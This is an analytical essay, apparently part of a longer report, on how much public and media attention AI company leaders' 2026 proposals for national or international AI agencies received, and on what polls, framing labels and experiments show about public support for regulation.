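Nearly all the available figures measure attention to AI in general rather than to the choice between a national and an international agency. Someone can worry about AI risk every day without knowing that Altman and Amodei emphasise different institutions.

### How much attention AI gets

At the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). More speakers mentioned AI than climate change or human rights. But the 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the increase reflects everything that has happened in AI since then, and the company leaders' proposals are a small part of that.

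The count also includes speeches on very different subjects. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that President Trump promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in", while South Korea's president worried that its benefits would be unevenly distributed. Macron wanted governments to be able to audit models for themselves. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused technology companies of bypassing the UN. Only some of these remarks were about who should regulate AI. Delegates also had other reasons to mention AI. Days before the session opened, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", as the Center on International Cooperation notes.

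The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a before-and-after comparison for the American public. The centre surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The second round began after OpenAI's blueprint and Amodei's essay, and ended just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 percent in the first round and 76 percent in the second. The proposals didn't make AI feel like a much bigger story to most people, though the question might miss a growing interest in regulation because many people had already heard plenty about chatbots.

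Daily counts of news stories and online searches would be a better measure, especially if they separated stories about AI's dangers from stories about who should regulate it. Nobody seems to have published such counts for the announcements of June and July.

AI did become a higher political priority, but mostly after the companies had published their main proposals. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress. It was 7 percent in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. The share rose four points over the eight months in which those proposals appeared, and ten points in the next two. By then the public knew about several break-ins, and candidates in the midterm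 elections were arguing about data centres. Company leaders were also still calling for a slowdown, so their influence can't be ruled out. Even in October, AI was far behind the cost of living, which 61 percent chose.

### Whom journalists quote

Journalists covering AI rely heavily on industry sources. In one analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times, 67 percent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology and only 6 percent came from civil society. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a study of academics as sources, describes AI reporting as heavily influenced by industry hype.

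A reporter can quote a company without adopting its view. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading US daily newspapers, found that their coverage was mostly cautious and focused more on AI's present uses than on speculation about its future. The tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. Outside sources may make coverage more critical, or journalists may tend to quote only the company in stories about product launches, which would be fairly positive anyway.

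The tone of news coverage is a poor guide to a company's influence when the company itself is issuing the warning. A frightening story about Mythos could be bad publicity for AI and still help Anthropic argue for an agency. A better test would be whether stories about regulation mention options that no leading developer has proposed, such as the Sanders–Casar ban, and whether they quote anyone who opposes any new agency.

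The gloomy tone of American coverage also has older and broader causes than these proposals. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news stressed AI's dangers more than news elsewhere did, but much of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how negative the region's news is in general. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a 2017 analysis by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI. That analysis appeared six years before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The volume of coverage was also rising before 2026, and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites five studies that found a sharp increase.

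### An "FAA", a "FINRA" and an "IAEA" for AI

Axios's labels for the three main proposals came mostly from the leaders themselves, though Altman had cited other models besides the IAEA. The labels are convenient because few readers will study three long proposals, and they convey a real disagreement about whether the government alone should have the final say.

The labels also make the plans look further apart than they are. Someone who remembered only them could miss that OpenAI had proposed a federal law as well as Altman's international body, and that the other two also had international plans.

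The "FAA" and "FINRA" proposals are also more alike than their labels suggest. Amodei would accept private testers and Hassabis's reviews could become compulsory, so after a few years both plans might require developers to pass a private body's test under federal oversight. The FAA label suggests an agency responsible for the whole industry, but Amodei would allow models to be blocked only for four kinds of risk.

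Axios explained much of this in its article, under a headline about the leaders converging. The labels are more likely to mislead people who haven't read the article. They may also influence people's views of a plan through their feelings about air travel, Wall Street or nuclear weapons, but testing this would require an experiment in which people read the same plan under different names.

### What polls find, and how wording changes it

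*Common Ground 2026*, by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a national survey in which 80 percent of Americans favoured a new federal AI agency and 77 percent favoured an international treaty. Navigator found much less enthusiasm when it asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Only 33 percent picked a new federal agency, and 21 percent picked an international organisation such as one run by the UN.

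Both results can be right, because respondents in the Maryland survey could support an agency without giving up anything else, while Navigator's respondents had to rank it against other bodies. Someone could support an agency and still have more trust in independent experts, Navigator's most popular choice at 48 percent.

The table adds results from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a December 2025 Fox News poll, and an earlier Maryland survey, the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

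| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program for Public Consultation | 30 July–7 August 2025; 1,202 adults | A treaty banning autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it | 74% in favour |
| Fox News | December 2025; voters | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Program for Public Consultation | 11–26 February 2026; 2,509 adults | A federal agency to "monitor new AI programs", set out best practices and "enforce regulation" | 80% in favour |
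| Program for Public Consultation | Same survey | "An international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs" | 77% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% to 24% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Coordinating with allies on standards | 55% in favour, 26% against |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026; 1,690 adults | Federal power to block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 80% in favour |
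| Navigator Research | Early October 2026; Americans | Three bodies most trusted to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international body 21% |

Support for international action is 77 percent for a treaty, 55 percent for coordination with allies and 21 percent for a UN-style body. These questions differ in format, sample and date, so the UN's reputation may not explain the low figure for a UN-style body. None of the polls in the table required respondents to choose between a national and an international agency. The Navigator poll comes closest, but its respondents could pick both.

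In an AI Policy Institute survey, 57 percent of voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI-specific rules. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative included safety rules and other protections. A new agency would probably also get more support when compared with no regulation than with a serious plan to strengthen existing regulators. In the same survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question.

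The survey's highest figures came from agree-or-disagree statements. For example, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and the off-switch statement didn't mention any cost or explain how the switch would work. Comparing a formal review to the one for new drugs seemed to make little difference. Support was 68 percent with the comparison and 65 percent without it, though the two questions also differed in format.

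In the Fox News poll, government got more support than self-regulation. Fox listed three parts of government as separate answers, and together they got 61 percent, although the industry was the most common single answer. Trust in self-regulation was already low in 2023. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a poll from August of that year in which 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves and 56 percent supported a federal agency.

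The pollsters, samples and questions behind that 56 percent and the later 80 percent were too different to show that support for an agency has risen sharply. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters favored regulation by a "bipartisan government agency". The word "bipartisan" may have raised support, since trust in government depends partly on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the US government's ability to regulate AI.

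People also seem willing to trust an international body they know. Pew Research Center found that across 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 34 percent did not. The EU already has laws and courts, though, so this doesn't show how people would feel about a new UN authority.

Support for regulation can survive counterarguments. In the 2025 Maryland survey, people read a briefing and arguments from both sides before answering. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulating AI that makes important decisions convincing, but 79 percent still wanted such systems to pass a government test. Many people must therefore have found both sides persuasive, and a long political campaign might change their minds.

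Most of this support predated the proposals the companies published in June 2026. On 28 May, Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77 percent of registered voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Lewitus and Thomas described a 2024 survey in which voters favoured an international agency for large-scale AI projects. The company leaders may have made these ideas more respectable in Washington, but they didn't have to persuade most of the public that AI needed rules.

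### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics of the company leaders often complain that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

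Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

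As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is important because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5 percent standard by chance even if there were no real effects. The larger third experiment found no significant effect on rated impact, and its estimate was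 in the opposite direction.

Reading about AI catastrophe probably doesn't make people care much less about present harms, at least in the short run. But survey respondents can raise one rating without lowering another, while newspapers have limited front-page space and Congress has limited time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore leaves open whether such warnings distract institutions from present harms, through their agendas, their funding or the attention of regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

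The FRONTIER Act dropped the June draft's material on jobs, possibly because fear of catastrophe distracted Congress from the issue. But its sponsors may have just wanted a shorter bill, and showing that fear was the reason would require evidence from the drafting.

Critics also argue that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made people worry. Polls show concern about both kinds of harm. In the survey behind the Associated Press story, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

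### Whether changing proposals breed cynicism

Altman has changed his position on government approval twice, so it is reasonable to suspect that company leaders have confused people or made them cynical, but this is only a hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from Verasight's June 2026 survey. Forty-three percent of respondents said the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent said they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15 percent thought the motives were equally mixed, and 33 percent weren't sure.

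The survey found a lot of suspicion, but it can't show whether suspicion had grown or whether changes in the proposals caused it. Many people may not have noticed any changes. Verasight interviewed people while Anthropic's Fable and Mythos were switched off, and 56 percent weren't familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model's safety. People who haven't followed a dispute that large are unlikely to remember what Altman told a senator in 2025.

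The timing doesn't fit the hypothesis very well either. Altman called prior approval "disastrous" in May 2025, but *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that trust in the AI industry didn't peak until that October. It then declined before the proposals of June 2026. Napolitan News Service (2026) found a similar decline. In July 2025, registered voters who thought AI programs were good for America outnumbered those who thought them bad by 20 points, and by March 2026 the two groups were equal. The decline could be a delayed reaction to Altman's reversal, but worries about jobs and data centres are more likely causes.

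Some of the distrust is of the whole technology industry. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 percent of voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35 percent in 2019. This distrust doesn't necessarily hurt the proposals, because people who think companies write rules for their own benefit may want an agency for that reason. In Verasight's survey, 80 percent supported a federal power to block risky systems, which is much of what Amodei wants.

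### Separating proposals from incidents

A poll taken amid several events can't show which of them changed people's minds. The survey in the Associated Press story found that 64 percent of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that it ran from 24 to 28 September. The interviews began the day after the Security Council's meeting on AI, and on the day they ended, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues. President Xi visited Washington the same week.

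Annenberg's two rounds are more helpful because many of the same people answered both. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a two-point fall to a seven-point rise. Over the same months, opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points, so the survey could detect a large shift in opinion. The proposals therefore probably didn't cause a large rise in demand for regulation, unless something else offset it. A rise of a few points is still possible. The question also didn't cover what kind of agency people wanted.

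An experiment could separate the effects. Researchers would assign people at random to read about the Hugging Face break-in, a company leader's proposal for an agency, both, or an unrelated subject. Everyone would then say how high a priority AI should be and choose between a national and an international body. If about half the people in a group would choose a national body, an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups requires roughly

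16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 1,600 people per group

or 6,400 for all four groups, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Two more groups could test the cynicism hypothesis. Both would read Altman's current proposal, but one would first read what he said in 2023 and 2025. If the people who knew about the changes trusted him less, that would be direct evidence for the hypothesis.

Participants in an experiment read things they might never have seen otherwise, so researchers would also need daily polls and counts of news stories. They could compare the days after a proposal with the days after an incident. Hassabis's essay would be one of the better cases, because it came out a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but Bloomberg reported on the White House's similar plan three days after the essay. Researchers could still count the news stories from those three days, but it is too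 late to poll people on what they thought at the time.
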